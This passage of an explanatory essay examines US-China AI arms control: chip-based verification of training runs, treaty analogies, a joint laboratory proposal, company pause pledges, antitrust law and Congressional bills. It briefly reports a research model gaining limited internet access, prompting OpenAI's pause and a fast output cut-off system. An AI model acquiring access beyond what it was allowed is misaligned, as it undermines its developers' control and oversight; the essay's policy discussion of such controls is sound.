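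| Chance of finishing first | Gain from finishing | Reward for keeping the deal | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 30 | 10 | 8 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 60 | 10 | 42 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 30 | 10 | 68 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 60 | 10 | No deal possible |
| 30 per cent | 60 | 30 | 37 per cent |

Battleships were close to the first row because they took years to build and a few extra would not win a war. People who expect AI to improve itself suddenly and give its owner a decisive lead are describing the fourth row. If they also expect a race to end in disaster, they have more to gain by avoiding it, as in the last row, and a deal becomes possible again. Governments are therefore least likely to reach a deal when they fear losing to each other more than they fear the technology.

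Engineers may be able to design inspections that reveal less. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on, which is a short code calculated from the weights that can't be used to recover them. The developer would keep a record of its training run. Inspectors would repeat a small part of the run on computers that both sides trusted and check whether the fingerprint matched. A match would show that the developer had described the run honestly, and the inspectors wouldn't need to take the model away.

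But both sides would have to trust the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Chinese officials would probably be at least as suspicious of a chip openly designed to report on its user. Shavit's method also works only on chips that inspectors know about.

### The arguments over a deal

The best argument for a deal is that the American lead is temporary. Brundage and Werner think China will eventually have very powerful AI whatever the United States does, so the United States has an interest in making Chinese AI safe as well as its own. They suggest Trump's preference for practical bargains could help, because he would not insist that China share American values. A leading country that expects rivals to catch up also has a reason to sign early, as Britain did with the Washington Naval Treaty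 in 1922.

They propose that the two countries check each other by tracking computing power, starting with a small experiment. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. This showed each side which instruments worked and how much they revealed, though it set no limits on either country. An American and a Chinese team could likewise try to verify one harmless training run in each country.

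Sceptics reply that countries would lose far more by giving up AI than by giving up weapons. A government that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but a government that stops improving AI may miss out on new medicines and industries. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" for this reason, although they think the race is dangerous. The argument is weaker against a cap on training, because people could keep the benefits of existing models, though they would still lose whatever better models might have brought.

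Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. The fear that rivals would cheat is reasonable, because the Soviet biological weapons programme grew under a ban that had no inspections. But that fear is a stronger objection to an unverified promise than to a high, verified limit on large data centres.

The two countries would also have to decide how much each could build. An equal limit would erase the American lead in computing power, while a ratio like the 5:5:3 of 1922 would require China to accept second place. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the United States led by five to one in 2025. Chinese leaders have little reason to agree to that ratio if they expect to close the gap on their own.

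Goldstein and Salib propose avoiding the problem by having the two countries build AI together. A joint laboratory would merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, and the two governments would put their AI funding into it. Each country would receive its own version of every model, which would cost almost nothing because software can be copied. They would also share the computing power for running the models about equally, since a model is of little use without chips. Neither side would gain a decisive lead if both had the best model.

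The plan depends on the joint laboratory staying ahead of everyone else. If either country secretly built a better model, it would gain the advantage the plan is meant to prevent, so each would still want to inspect the other's data centres. The United States would give up the most. If the equal split covered all the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' data, the American share would fall from 75 to 45 per cent. Congress resisted a joint Moon landing and would probably like this idea less. A joint laboratory might also advance faster than either country alone, so it could end the rivalry without slowing the technology.

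Both camps could support smaller steps. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control but recommend sharing information to build confidence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the two governments start with technical details that reveal nothing sensitive. The September dialogue could serve this purpose if it became a regular meeting.

### What companies have promised

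In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified, and it has kept competing.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety cited this decision that November, when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

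In June Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in the lead. It said that a credible slowdown needed several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Hughes made much the same argument about navies in 1921. This position also suits a company that would rather not stop, since nobody has yet built the means of verification.

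Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help develop tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, as going further and saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

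In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as regulators place supervisors inside some banks. The evaluators would check training as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and a slower pace, and their governments would try to coordinate with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with them. The evaluators could let American rivals trust each other without seeing each other's secrets, but Beijing would hardly accept the findings of evaluators that American companies had chosen.

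OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The pause shows that a large developer can stop quickly when it wants to, but it had little effect on the race because OpenAI was fixing its own security and did not ask its rivals to stop.

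Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its behaviour. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving its successors. If it released a new frontier model every three months, its researchers would go without the newest one for about a sixth of the time, though they could still use the previous one.

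Anthropic made these delays unilaterally. It gave something up by delaying, which is better evidence of concern than signing a statement. But it chose the length of the delays and announced the six-week one after it had begun, whereas under the pledge it dropped in February, competitors would have known in advance when it intended to stop. No competitor has announced a matching delay.

The White House's own agreement with the industry commits companies to less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

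### Competition law and Congress

Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to hold back better models would look like a cartel restricting supply. A safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors could not justify such a rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

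A company can legally pause on its own, and companies can probably agree on common safety tests. Agreeing on how fast to improve their models is legally riskier, which is why Amodei says that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve certain voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against competition lawsuits. Nobody has tested whether the Act would cover an agreement to slow down AI.

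Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every American developer. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits considered warning signs. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the listed traits would cover existing systems. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

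Amodei's November essay proposes a milder law that would require risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and give some control over the general pace of development. He would let states pass stricter rules in most areas. A confidential bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress weeks earlier was weaker. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that catastrophe was imminent, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws.

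An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Trump also played down the need to slow down when he spoke to reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If a later government passed such a law, the United States would be restraining itself first, as it did with biological weapons in 1969 and short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. China might follow if its leaders already wanted to slow down. They could at least read the law and watch American courts enforce it, and the law's inspectors in American data centres would produce the kind of records a treaty would need.
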